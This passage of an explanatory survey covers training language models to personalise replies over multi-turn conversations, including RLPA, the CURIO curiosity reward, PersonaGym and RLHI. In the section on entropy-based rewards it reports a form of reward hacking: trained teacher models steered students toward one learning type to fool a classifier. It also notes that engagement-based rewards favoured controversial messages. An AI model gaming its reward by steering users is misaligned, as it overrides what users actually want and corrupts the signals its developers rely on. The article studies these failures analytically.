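| SFT, then DPO | 44.0 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Online RL gave the best result for both kinds of writing, but only by about one point over SFT and DPO. For drawings it gained six points, which only brought the model back to its score after SFT, before DPO lowered it. These gains are much smaller than RLPA's 28-point lead over DPO in Zhao and colleagues' table. The scales differ, GRPO started from a model that had already learned a good deal, and errors have less room to build up over five turns than over ten. Even so, much of RLPA's lead probably came from training on the same reward used in the test, which all the methods do here.

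Without training or instructions, the model kept revising a single draft, and in stories 91% of its three-turn stretches contained nothing else. After SFT, it offered options or asked questions in all three turns of 43% of stretches, even when the user had become clear about what to write. A judge rated the SFT model's interactivity on stories at 90.4 out of 100, compared with 62.9 for the model with instructions alone, although the SFT model uncovered fewer of the user's wishes. It had learned to offer choices as the teacher did, but not when to stop. Running DPO after SFT partly corrected this, presumably because the DPO pairs include turns where offering more options was the worse response.

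Kim and colleagues tested whether the gains depended on how Gemini 3 Flash, the model used in training, simulated the user. In the comparison using Llama-3.1-8B, their SFT and DPO model led the best alternative by 3.5 points when Gemini simulated the user, 4.4 with GPT-5.4-mini and 2.8 with Claude Haiku 4.5. RLPA has not been tested with different models simulating the user.

In a user study, 75 people each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the SFT and DPO model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with instructions. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants finished faster with the trained model and were satisfied with it earlier. The study did not include the GRPO model, so it provides no evidence about online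 RL with real users.

### Fresh answers to fixed histories

RLPA trains the model on fresh replies and has a simulated user react to them. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also uses fresh replies, but its chat histories are fixed, so the user doesn't react to what the model writes. GPT-5 generated these long histories for 1,000 personas. In them, users reveal their preferences incidentally, for example by asking for help with an email that mentions a favourite food. Each history ends with a new question, and the model has to either pick the one answer of four that suits this user or write its own.

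They trained Qwen3-4B on 18,000 of these questions, first with 300 steps of SFT and then with GRPO, which sampled eight answers to each question and rewarded those that matched the user's preference. The model reached 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on written answers, beating both SFT on the same data and GPT-5-Chat, which scored 45.6% and 46.2%. So online RL can improve on SFT even without a live user. Part of the benefit that Zhao and colleagues attribute to interaction may come from rewarding the model's own answers, although questions at the end of a history don't test whether a model can keep a conversation going.

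The source of the reward mattered too. Jiang and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% multiple-choice questions, which a program can check, and 20% written answers, which three copies of GPT-5-Chat scored. A model trained only on written answers scored 3.7 points lower on them than a model trained on the mixture. They suspect that the judges' scores are too unstable to learn from alone. RLPA's response reward comes entirely from a judge, and its profile reward also needs one to count the matches.

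In a second experiment, the model read the history in pieces of up to 5,000 tokens. After each piece it rewrote its memory, a prose profile of at most 2,048 tokens, and at the end it answered from that memory alone. RLPA compares each profile with the true persona, but here the only reward was for the final answer, so recording a detail about the user helped only if the detail proved useful. The scores rose to 55.2% and 60.7%, which suggests that a model can learn to keep a good profile without ever seeing a correct one. However, according to *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a successor benchmark built from real people's anonymised activity, memories repeatedly rewritten in this way still lose information from the middle of long histories.

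## The curiosity reward: paying a model to find out who the user is

Asking the user a question often helps only later in the conversation. If Tom asks how to save his flat loaf and the model asks how much time he has, he gets no help until the next turn, when the advice fits into the hour before his children wake up. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces CURIO, a training method that rewards the model for a question as soon as the user answers it. The reward is larger when the answer reveals more about the user.

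### One score for a whole conversation

CURIO builds on a method that Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues at Google developed in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024). They argued against labelling replies one at a time, which is ALOE's approach, because a rater comparing a direct answer with a clarifying question can't tell which is better without seeing how the user responds to the question and what the model does with the response. They therefore collected preferences between complete conversations.

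Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, wrote the conversations, in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the Taj Mahal to a student. Each student prefers one of four ways of learning: discussion, lectures, hands-on activities, or stories and games. Each also has a set reaction to other methods, such as becoming rude or anxious. The teacher also has a favourite method and doesn't know the student's preference at the start. Gemini wrote both sides of a dialogue at once, and its instructions gave the teacher only a small chance of success. In one example, a student asks for a discussion and the teacher answers that "class discussions are a waste of time".

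Training then had four steps:

1. SFT on the dialogues produced a teacher model and a student model. Both were versions of T5, an older Google model, with either 770 million or three billion parameters.
2. The two models held new conversations with each other, and Gemini Ultra compared the finished conversations in pairs. Its instructions favoured clear, enthusiastic teaching and students who feel free to ask questions. They didn't mention learning preferences.
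3. A reward model learned from these judged labels to score any finished conversation.
4. The teacher model practised on the student model. Each conversation received one score at the end, and online RL updated the teacher, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

With the three-billion-parameter model, this multi-turn RLHF beat SFT alone in 89.9% of comparisons and RLHF on single-reply labels in 82.0%. With the smaller model, it beat single-reply RLHF in only 54.8%. Gemini Ultra was the judge here as well, and Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up really aimed to match Gemini's preferences, not people's. They also had a better method, in which a preference model compares two newly generated conversations instead of scoring each one. The best version of this method beat multi-turn RLHF in 86.1% of comparisons with the larger model. Wan and colleagues used multi-turn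 RLHF as their baseline, so they compared CURIO with the weaker of Shani and colleagues' two methods.

### Why a model may never learn to ask

The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier action led to a later reward. If a ten-turn lesson scores highly, the score doesn't show whether the opening question, a good example in the fourth turn or an easy student was responsible. Like PPO, Shani and colleagues' training method uses a second network to estimate the expected score, so a useful question can get credit for raising that estimate. But the network has to learn the value of questions from the same final scores, which takes many conversations.

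An uneven mix of users makes personalisation harder to learn. Suppose 70% of students like hands-on activities and 30% like stories, and a lesson scores 1 if it suits the student and 0 if it doesn't. A model that always uses hands-on activities averages 0.7. One that asks first and follows the answer averages 1, but one that asks and then always gives a hands-on lesson still averages 0.7. Asking therefore doesn't raise the score until the model uses the answers, and the model can't learn to use answers it never receives. Training can easily settle on hands-on lessons for everyone.

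A reward model that isn't given the student's type adds to the problem, because its scores mostly reflect the majority's preferences. Wan and colleagues address this by rewarding the dialogue model for finding out the student's type, separately from rewarding it for using that information.

### A belief about a hidden type

They formally describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the model can't see part of its situation. The visible part is the conversation so far, $s_t$, and the hidden part is the user's type, $u$. The model chooses a reply $a_t$, and both the user's answer and the reward for the reply may depend on $u$.

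A belief $b_t$ assigns a probability to each possible type. After the user answers, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(u)\;\propto\;P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,u)\;b_t(u).$$

The first factor is the probability that a user of type $u$ would have given this answer. Suppose a student is either a story lover or a hands-on learner, each with probability 0.5. The teacher asks whether the student would rather build a model of the lungs or hear a story about them. If story lovers choose the story 80% of the time and hands-on learners 20% of the time, a student who chooses it is a story lover with probability 0.8. If the student's next message is 2.25 times as likely to come from a story lover, that probability rises to 0.9. If the teacher had instead asked "Are you ready to start?", the probability would have stayed at 0.5 after the answer, because both types would answer alike.

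The expected reward for a reply is its average over the possible types:

$$R_b(s_t,b_t,a_t)=\sum_u b_t(u)\,R(s_t,a_t\mid u).$$

On the 0-to-1 scale above, either kind of lesson is worth 0.5 when the model assigns equal probability to both user types. When it assigns 0.9 to one type, the lesson for that type is worth 0.9. Knowing the user's type is therefore valuable even without a special reward for it, provided that $R$ depends on that type.

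A separate language model, the user model, reads the conversation after each turn and estimates the probability of each user type. Training involves four models, according to Wan and colleagues' project page: the model being trained, the simulated user, the reward model that scores the finished conversation, and the user model. The training program has the true type because the researchers assigned it to the simulated user, but no such label exists for real people.

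The formulation also assumes that the list of types is known and that a user's type doesn't change during the conversation. Tom fits these assumptions poorly because he may want short answers only after a night shift.

### Rewarding improvement

Wan and colleagues turn the belief into a reward by means of a potential, a function $\phi$ that measures how good a belief is. One version is the probability of the true type $u^*$, minus the probability that a blind guess would give it:

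$$\phi_{\text{acc}}(b)=b(u^*)-\frac{1}{|U|},$$

where $|U|$ is the number of types. Another takes the logarithm, $\phi_{\text{log-acc}}(b)=\log b(u^*)+\log|U|$. Both are zero when the user model knows nothing. The reward for a turn is then

$$r_t=R_b(s_t,b_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1})-\phi(b_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. The last two terms reward the change in the potential over the turn.

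This form comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Extra rewards had already caused problems in a 1990s experiment, where a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, because each lap earned the extra reward again. Ng and colleagues proved that an extra reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged if it equals the difference in a potential between one state and the next, and that any other kind may change it unless one makes further assumptions about the problem. Later researchers extended the result to beliefs about hidden states.

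The proof rests on a cancellation. When the extra terms are added up over $T$ turns, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1})-\phi(b_t)\big]=\gamma^T\phi(b_T)-\phi(b_0).$$

As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero. If the potential is bounded, only $-\phi(b_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting belief, not on what the model does. The extra reward therefore adds the same amount to every strategy's total reward and can't change which strategy is best. It can still help training, because the model receives it immediately after a good question.

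The table shows what happens when the belief in the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9 and stays there. It leaves out discounting and the score at the end of the conversation.

| Turn | Belief afterwards | Gain in accuracy | Gain in log accuracy | Accuracy itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each later turn | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
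| Total after ten turns | | 0.4 | 0.59 | 3.9 |

The two differential rewards stop once the model has nothing more to learn about the user. The reward for accuracy itself continues throughout the conversation, so a model can collect more of it by talking for longer. RLPA's profile reward works the same way, although RLPA limits training conversations to ten turns. The reward in *DISCOVERLLM* is differential because it counts only the wishes uncovered in the current turn.

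The guarantee is weaker for conversations that end, because the final potential then doesn't vanish. In the table, a conversation that reveals the user's type earns 0.4 in total and one that reveals nothing earns 0. To make the extra reward exactly neutral, we would have to subtract the 0.4 on the last turn. Otherwise the reward favours ending the conversation with an accurate belief, which may be desirable but changes the objective. Even without the subtraction, the model can't collect the same 0.4 twice.

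### Recommending exercise

In Wan and colleagues' first experiment, the model acts as a health adviser. It talks to a simulated user for several turns and then recommends an exercise strategy. The user has a fixed profile that includes age, personality and injuries, and rules written in advance determine the right strategy for that profile. The model receives the final reward only if it recommends that strategy.

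| Training | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| SFT | 54.0% |
| SFT, then multi-turn RLHF | 68.5% |
| SFT, then multi-turn RLHF with the best curiosity reward | 87.5% |

Adding the curiosity reward to multi-turn RLHF improved results more than moving from SFT to multi-turn RLHF had, and it removed about 60% of the remaining errors. The result is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several rewards, but a 19-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even with only 200 test conversations.

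This is the clearest evidence for the method because a program can check the recommendation against the rules, so no judge model is needed to compare conversations. The final reward also depends on the user, as the theory requires. Both RL methods train the model toward the same goal here, and the curiosity reward mainly makes that goal easier to reach.

Wan and colleagues also found that the baseline did much worse with new users than with those seen in training. They suspect that it memorised links between superficial details and strategies, such as a certain job and a certain exercise plan. Rewarding a model for telling users apart encourages it to ask about whatever distinguishes them, which also works with new users. This explanation is plausible, and the rewarded model's smaller gap between familiar and new users supports it. Counting how many relevant facts each model had learned before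 making its recommendation would test it more directly.

The experiment doesn't measure how tiresome the questions are. Tom might well tolerate one question about his sleep but not six in a row, whereas the simulated user answers however many the adviser asks. The curiosity reward depends only on what the answers reveal.

### Teaching two kinds of student

The second experiment reused Shani and colleagues' teaching dialogues, in which the student prefers to learn through either hands-on activities or storytelling. The teacher should suit that preference and also give a good lesson. Gemini compared each trained teacher's conversations with those of the multi-turn RLHF baseline, once for how well they suited the student's true preference and once for overall quality.

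The win rates differ considerably between versions of the paper. The table gives the July 2025 revision's figures first, with figures from another version in brackets. A figure above 50% means the teacher with the curiosity reward did better than the baseline.

| Curiosity reward | Personalisation | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 57.28% (75.25%) | 28.16% (40.25%) |
| Gain in log accuracy | 75.95% (74%) | 54.43% (57.5%) |
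| Accuracy itself | 92.09% (63%) | 12.66% (40.5%) |

All three rewards improved personalisation in both versions. The gain in log accuracy is the only reward with stable results, and the only one that didn't lower lesson quality. The reward for accuracy itself went from the lowest personalisation score of the three to by far the highest, while its quality score fell sharply. Both July figures could be explained by a teacher that kept returning to how the student likes to learn and hardly taught anything. Judges would then find many signs of personalisation but rate almost any other conversation as a better lesson.

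On their project page, Wan and colleagues describe the quality achieved with log accuracy as significantly higher than the baseline's. The July figure of 54.43% doesn't quite support this. All six July percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 316, and with that many comparisons the margin of error is at least five and a half points, so a tie is still possible. Even a tie would be a respectable result, because the quality judge used the same prompt that had produced the reward model's labels. The baseline had therefore trained for exactly this test, and the curious teacher performed about as well while also adapting to the student.

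Nobody has measured the quality of these lessons independently, because Gemini wrote the dialogues behind the simulated students, labelled the reward data and judged the results. No real student took part, and the tests measure whether a lesson matched a stated preference, not whether anyone learned about the lungs.

The baseline was also a weak comparison for personalisation. It had found a teaching style it called "role-playing video", which was neither of the two true styles but earned a high score from the reward model. If it used this style with everyone, a teacher that adapted even slightly would have won many of the comparisons. With only two possible styles, asking "Would you rather do an activity or hear a story?" is enough to identify the right one. Wan and colleagues should have included an untrained model told to ask this first and follow the answer. Without that comparison, it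 is hard to tell how much of the improvement required reinforcement learning.

These results are also puzzling because the reward model wasn't given the student's type. If the differential rewards left the best behaviour unchanged, they could have helped the teacher reach a high score sooner, but they couldn't have made personalisation part of the goal. Perhaps lessons that suit the student also earn higher scores, because the student in the transcript sounds happier, and the baseline never learned this. Or the reward for the final belief may have changed the goal. Training both teachers for much longer would help to decide between these explanations, because a difference that comes only from faster learning should shrink.

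### Steering the user towards a type

Wan and colleagues also tried rewards that don't use the true type. These are based on the entropy of the belief,

$$H(b)=-\sum_u b(u)\log b(u),$$

the same measure of uncertainty that Singh and colleagues applied to their preference labels. A fall in entropy means that the user model has become more certain, whether or not it is right. Such a reward has an obvious attraction, because it would also work with real users, whose type nobody knows.

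Teachers trained this way did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. When a student said they liked stories, the teacher would insist on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behaviour". The teacher had learned to make every conversation look like one with a hands-on learner, which made the user model's prediction certain and earned the reward. The teacher was exploiting a classifier and had no need to please the student, so this differs from manipulating users for their approval.

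If the user model were perfectly calibrated, so that it was right 80% of the time when it gave a probability of 0.8, entropy would be a safe substitute for the true label. The average of $\log b(u^*)$ would then be $\sum_u b(u)\log b(u)$, which is $-H(b)$. The expected fall in entropy would therefore equal the expected gain in log accuracy, and the two rewards would favour the same questions. They favour different questions only when the teacher can mislead the user model, which RL on the entropy reward encourages it to do.

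Suppose half the students like hands-on activities and half like stories, and the user model starts at 0.5. A teacher that pushes its belief to 0.95 for "hands-on" with every student would earn the following:

| Reward | Hands-on student | Story student | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Gain in log accuracy | 0.64 | −2.30 | −0.83 |

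Steering increases the entropy reward, makes no difference on average to the accuracy reward, and lowers the log accuracy reward, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. This may be one reason log accuracy gave the best balance of personalisation and quality in the experiment. The middle row also shows that using the true label in the reward isn't enough to discourage steering. If 70% of the students were hands-on learners, steering would earn an average of 0.18 under the accuracy reward, so the model could still learn to steer students towards the majority label, though honest questions would earn more.

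The simulated students may have made the trick easier. According to their instructions, some students in Shani and colleagues' dialogues "might adapt to other methods". A story lover who politely goes along with building a paper lung gives the user model evidence for the wrong type. Real people adapt too. If a chatbot keeps giving Ines two-line answers, she may stop asking why, and her messages will begin to look like Tom's. The training program can catch this mistake with a simulated Ines because it has her persona. A system that learns from the real Ines has no persona to check against, and the user model's growing confidence about her isn't evidence that it is right.

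## Labels taken from what the user does next: PersonaGym and RLHI

CURIO's best rewards depend on knowing the user's true type, which is available only for simulated users. Real users provide other evidence when they respond to a reply by complaining, asking for something else or stopping. Ma and colleagues built outcome labels into PersonaGym, which generates conversations with simulated users. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used real people's logged conversations, and called their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI).

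### How PersonaGym makes a conversation

A PersonaGym persona is a list of features with values, such as "risk posture: risk-averse" or "time sensitivity: urgent". Some features describe the person, some describe how they deal with a chatbot, and others describe what they want from a reply, such as its length or format. ALOE's personas have no separate entry for this third group.

Ma and colleagues have the program hide some features at random before it writes the simulated user's instructions, because a real person's history never reveals everything about them. But the simulated user works only from those instructions, so a hidden feature can't influence its messages. If the program hides Tom's impatience, the simulated Tom has no reason to be impatient, and no model could infer the trait from what he writes.

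The opening message comes from a pool of about 15,600 questions in public datasets, many of them about maths, code, chemistry or school science. Half the time, the user model rewrites the question in the persona's style. Otherwise it leaves the question as it is, because real people often state a task without revealing any preference. An assistant model replies, and the user model either writes a follow-up or ends the conversation.

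A separate model, the distractor, makes some of the user's messages messier, at one of three levels. Suppose Tom's original message is "Give me three steps to save a flat sourdough loaf by eight o'clock."

| Level of noise | What changes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | The wording, but not the meaning | "3 steps to save flat sourdoh by 8 pls" |
| Missing information | Details that the assistant needs | "How do I save this loaf? Quick version, like last time." |
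| Unclear intent | The goal itself | "Save the loaf, or maybe I should start again. Keep it short but explain everything." |

The guide to PersonaGym's *Distractor System* lists the surface level at 50%. Human annotators rated the plausibility of the noise 4.94 out of 5 on average.

The resulting dataset, PersonaAtlas, has about 2,000 personas and more than 10,000 conversations. Each conversation takes about 17,700 generated tokens on average, which cost $0.25 at GPT-5.2's prices in February 2026. At that rate, 10,000 conversations cost about $2,500, or 0.5% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small human-data contract.

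### When a follow-up counts as a failure

PersonaGym labels the reply at turn $t$ by

$$y_t = 1-\mathbb{I}[\text{the user follows up at turn } t],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A conversation that the user ends therefore contains exactly one success, the last reply, and every earlier reply is a failure. The label depends entirely on a reply's position.

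A preset number of turns may determine when the simulated user stops. In the code shown in PersonaGym's *Interaction Generation*, the function that decides whether to continue also receives a target number of turns, which is three in the example. If the user model keeps to that target, the third reply counts as a success only because of its position.

In one sample conversation, the user asks for a playful poem about birdsong for a team's moodboard. They reply "Love the zipper-of-song + peach syrup!" and ask for a calmer version, so the rule marks the first poem as a failure even though the user liked it. The user's persona includes a "follow-up tendency" with the value "deep dive", so this user would probably have continued after almost any good reply.

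Another sample ends with a reply that should have disappointed the user, who is in a hurry and has little tolerance for errors. The user is writing advertising copy for a clothes-drying frame and, in their last message, asks for five lines of 8 to 12 words each and a revised sentence about mounting and material. Two of the five lines in the reply have only seven words, and the revised sentence leaves out the material. Because the conversation ends there, the reply counts as a success under the rule.

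Differences in habit can distort the labels even if users are equally easy to please. Suppose two users, Tom and Ines, are each satisfied by 60% of replies, and a follow-up question marks a reply as a failure. Tom follows up after 20% of the replies that satisfy him and 90% of those that don't. Ines is more curious, and follows up after 80% of the replies that satisfy her and 95% of those that don't. Of the replies marked as failures, 25% actually satisfied Tom, but 56% satisfied Ines. Training on her labels would discourage explanations that make her want to know more.

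Human annotators agreed with 89.33% of the outcome labels, but this doesn't validate the rule, because Ma and colleagues asked them whether the user was likely to continue with questions or corrections, not whether the reply was good. An annotator who expects the birdsong user to ask for another version would agree with the "failure" label, even though the user loved the poem.

### PPOpt: changing the prompt instead of the assistant

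Ma and colleagues used PersonaAtlas to train Personalized Prompt Optimization (PPOpt), a model that rewrites a user's message before the assistant sees it. PPOpt reads the user's past conversations and the first message of a new one. It writes a profile of the user, then rewrites the message to ask for the kind of reply this user would like. The assistant stays unchanged, so the method also works with closed commercial models.

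Training starts with SFT on examples that GPT-5.2 generates from the persona as well as the history. In one example, GPT-5.2 infers that the user is rushed and cautious from their questions about school-safe devilled eggs and a team event. It then writes a prompt about the legal risks of book reviews, with a request for bullet points and a single "safest default" checklist.

Ma and colleagues say this stage teaches the output format and a plausible first guess. It probably teaches more than that, because they keep an example only if a judge model prefers the reply generated from the rewritten prompt. *UserRL* (2025), which trained models with simulated users on other interactive tasks, also found an initial SFT stage essential for online RL.

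Online RL with GRPO then samples eight attempts for each case and scores them by

$$R=\lambda_{\text{prof}}\,r_{\text{prof}}+\lambda_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}}.$$

The profile reward $r_{\text{prof}}$ is a judge's rating, scaled from 0 to 1, of how well the inferred profile matches the persona. The task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the reply to the rewritten prompt over the reply to the original, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each reward.

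Neither of PPOpt's rewards uses the outcome labels, although Ma and colleagues introduce them as a signal for RL. PPOpt learns from judged rewards and uses the follow-ups only as text in the history. For example, a request to keep a television review "spoiler-light" reveals a preference whether the previous reply is labelled a success or a failure. PPOpt's results are therefore no evidence for or against the labelling rule.

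The ablation compared three versions of the training on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B. SFT alone made all three models' replies considerably more personalised. RL without the profile reward had erratic effects and made Qwen3 worse. RL with both rewards gave the best results throughout.

The profile reward may have helped so much because the task reward is coarse. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same case. If each rewritten prompt has a 90% chance of beating the original, all eight attempts win 43% of the time, and the task reward then provides nothing to learn from, though the profile reward can still rank the attempts. Without a run that used only the profile reward, it is hard to tell how much the task reward contributed.

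In the main comparison, GPT-5.2 scored replies from Llama-3.3-70B, which served as the unchanged assistant.

| Prompt given to the assistant | Personalisation | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 5.41 | 8.48 |
| Original message with the user's history added | 6.94 | 7.89 |
| Message rewritten by PPOpt | 7.20 | 8.26 |

Adding the history to the prompt, without any training, produced 85% of PPOpt's improvement in personalisation. PPOpt's extra 0.26 points could be noise, because in another set of tests the same assistant's score with original messages, which doesn't involve PPOpt, varied by 0.30 points (from 6.68 to 6.98). PPOpt has a clearer advantage in task completion, which it lowered by 0.22 points, compared with 0.59 for adding the history. This is presumably because it passes on the few preferences that matter and leaves out the rest of the old conversations.

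Ma and colleagues tested PPOpt on what they call a real-world test set. PersonaGym generated the conversations, and 99 people recruited through Prolific edited the user's messages to fit assigned profiles. Personalisation rose from 5.49 to between 7.10 and 7.35, depending on which model served as PPOpt, and task completion fell by at most 0.10. The test shows that PPOpt can handle human wording, but the preferences were still invented.

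### RLHI: learning from real complaints

RLHI uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations between real people and ChatGPT. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the users' messages. Leaving out the opening messages, the shares were:

| Type of follow-up | Share |
|---|---|
| New request | 55% |
| Another attempt at the same task, with feedback | 36% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 7% |
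| Praise | 2% |

PersonaGym's rule would count the reply before each of these messages as a failure, but 57% of the messages are new requests or praise. Jin and colleagues give some support to the other half of the rule, because they attribute the scarcity of praise to satisfied users leaving.

Their first method, User-Guided Rewrites, uses only the second type in the table. For example, if a user asks the model to redo an answer with statistics, the model revises its earlier reply to include them. The revision becomes the preferred reply and the original the rejected one. The model also summarises the user's message history in up to five points about how they like to be answered. Jin and colleagues call this summary a persona, although it describes a real person, and they include it in the prompt during DPO.

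The user's complaint is often about a different reply from the one the model revises. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new assistant replies. A complaint that ChatGPT's essay was too short may therefore be used to revise a Llama essay that was long enough.

Some of the messages counted as complaints are ordinary follow-up questions. In one of the paper's examples of feedback, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then asks how that world's social classes interpret it. The second question looks more like interest in the answer than dissatisfaction with it.

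The second method, User-Based Rewards, also covers requests without any feedback. The model generates 64 replies, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scores them using the user's summary. The highest-scoring reply becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. These are judged labels, because they don't directly use the user's next message.

Jin and colleagues call both methods reinforcement learning. The first trains on stored pairs, so it is offline preference training in the terms used here. The second generates and scores new replies during training, so it counts as online RL even though it uses the DPO loss.

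### What the real follow-ups added

For the main test, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations from each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's reply with ChatGPT's original. The table shows win rates when the model's prompt included a summary of the user's earlier conversations.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
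|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| New replies written without the feedback | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.3% |
| User-Guided Rewrites | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| Reward model without the user's summary | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| User-Based Rewards | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |

Both methods scored about eight points higher on personalisation than versions that did not use information about the user, but most of the overall gain came from general preference training. The reward model without the summary produced 81% of the improvement from User-Based Rewards. Similarly, unpersonalised training accounted for most of FSPO's lead with simulated users.

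For both methods, SFT on the preferred replies did worse than preference training, on this test and on standard ones. The preferred replies came from the same small model that Jin and colleagues were training, so, unlike in ALOE, SFT had no stronger teacher to imitate.

The quality filter had a much larger effect than the choice between the two methods. User-Guided Rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with the filter, but only 2.5 without it. On standard tests, the gains were 17.7 points with the filter and 3.3 without it. The filter discards a revision if the reward model scores it below the original, so which real complaints are used depends on the model's scores. It also requires the rejected reply to be long, because short replies tend to come from vague prompts. That may remove many of the exchanges in which someone like Tom asks a short question and wants a short answer.

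The number of users also mattered. Data from 1,268 people produced a better model than the same amount from 10 people, and the advantage grew with more data. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that reward models trained on WildChat improved when the data came from ten times as many users, at every dataset size. Both findings agree with Barreto and colleagues' argument for collecting preferences from many people, and these users do differ from one another.

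In a human evaluation, ten people each judged 50 replies. They preferred User-Guided Rewrites to the untrained model 72.6% of the time, and User-Based Rewards 74.0% of the time. These annotators judged on behalf of WildChat users, not in their own conversations. The comparison also left out the models trained without information about the user, so it can't show whether the annotators preferred the replies because they were personalised or because they were better in general.

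### How noisy real follow-ups are

Estimates of how often WildChat users react to a reply differ widely. Peng and colleagues found explicit feedback in 18% of follow-ups. In Jin and colleagues' data, the three types of follow-up other than new requests make up 45%. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of the 179 follow-ups they list by turn, or 92%.

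Part of the difference comes from sampling, because nearly half of those 179 messages were from the fifth turn or later, where corrections are common. The rest comes largely from different definitions. Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot, for example, as negative feedback, since the first reply evidently didn't do everything the user wanted. Peng and colleagues classify a relevant follow-up question as "positive engagement", a sign that the reply was good. Ines's question about yeast would therefore make the reply a success in *WildReward* and a failure in PersonaGym.

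Rewarding replies that keep people talking has its own risks. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested several such signals on an earlier generation of chatbots. Rewarding messages that the user replied to led to the most controversial messages, possibly because provocative messages reliably get an answer.

Liu and colleagues tested whether feedback helps in training. One method, KTO, learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it needs no preference pairs. For the other methods, GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to messages whose original replies had drawn complaints. It was shown the complaint in some cases but not in others, and the researchers then used SFT to train two small models on the new replies. MT-Bench has short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex ones. Higher scores are better on both.

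| Training on WildChat data | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on good and bad labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| SFT on replies written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| SFT on replies written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the complex ones, where Mistral lost 20 points. Training on new replies to randomly chosen messages gave better WildBench results than training on new replies to messages that had led to complaints.

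A likely reason is that a reply written with the complaint answers a request the user hadn't yet made. Suppose Tom asks how to fix flat bread and only afterwards mentions that he has an hour. A one-hour fix suits Tom but is poor advice for most people who send his first message. Liu and colleagues saw this effect when they used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new reply on data from LMSYS, another collection of chats. Replies written with the complaint won 48% of comparisons when the reward model's input included the complaint, but only 19% when it included just the original message.

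RLHI found the opposite, that revisions guided by feedback beat those written without it. The difference may come from the summary of the user that RLHI puts in the prompt. If the prompt states that Tom is usually short of time, the model can learn to give quick fixes to people like him instead of to everyone. RLHI also filtered its pairs and used DPO, so the summary isn't the only possible explanation.

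Some user feedback rewards behaviour that developers want to prevent. Liu and colleagues found that people often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Complaints about justified refusals also penalise the model for behaving correctly. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels in a dataset of 186,000, or about 0.3%. Without the corrections, their reward model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal was 28.5% instead of 90.4%. A small share of wrong labels can have this large an effect if they all concern the same kind of request.

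### Learning from the follow-up without a label

It is possible to avoid deciding whether a follow-up is good or bad. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the follow-up to the same model as a hint and calculate how it would change the probability of each token in the original reply:

$$A_t=\log q_t-\log p_t.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives the reply's token at position $t$ without the follow-up, and $q_t$ is the probability it gives the same token with the follow-up in its context. Training makes a token more probable if $A_t$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The model gives the extra words a lower probability when the objection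 is in its context, so training makes them less probable.

If a user instead moves on from a draft email to ask for 27 times 4, the values stay close to zero and the model barely changes. The method can therefore handle new requests that PersonaGym's rule would treat as failures.

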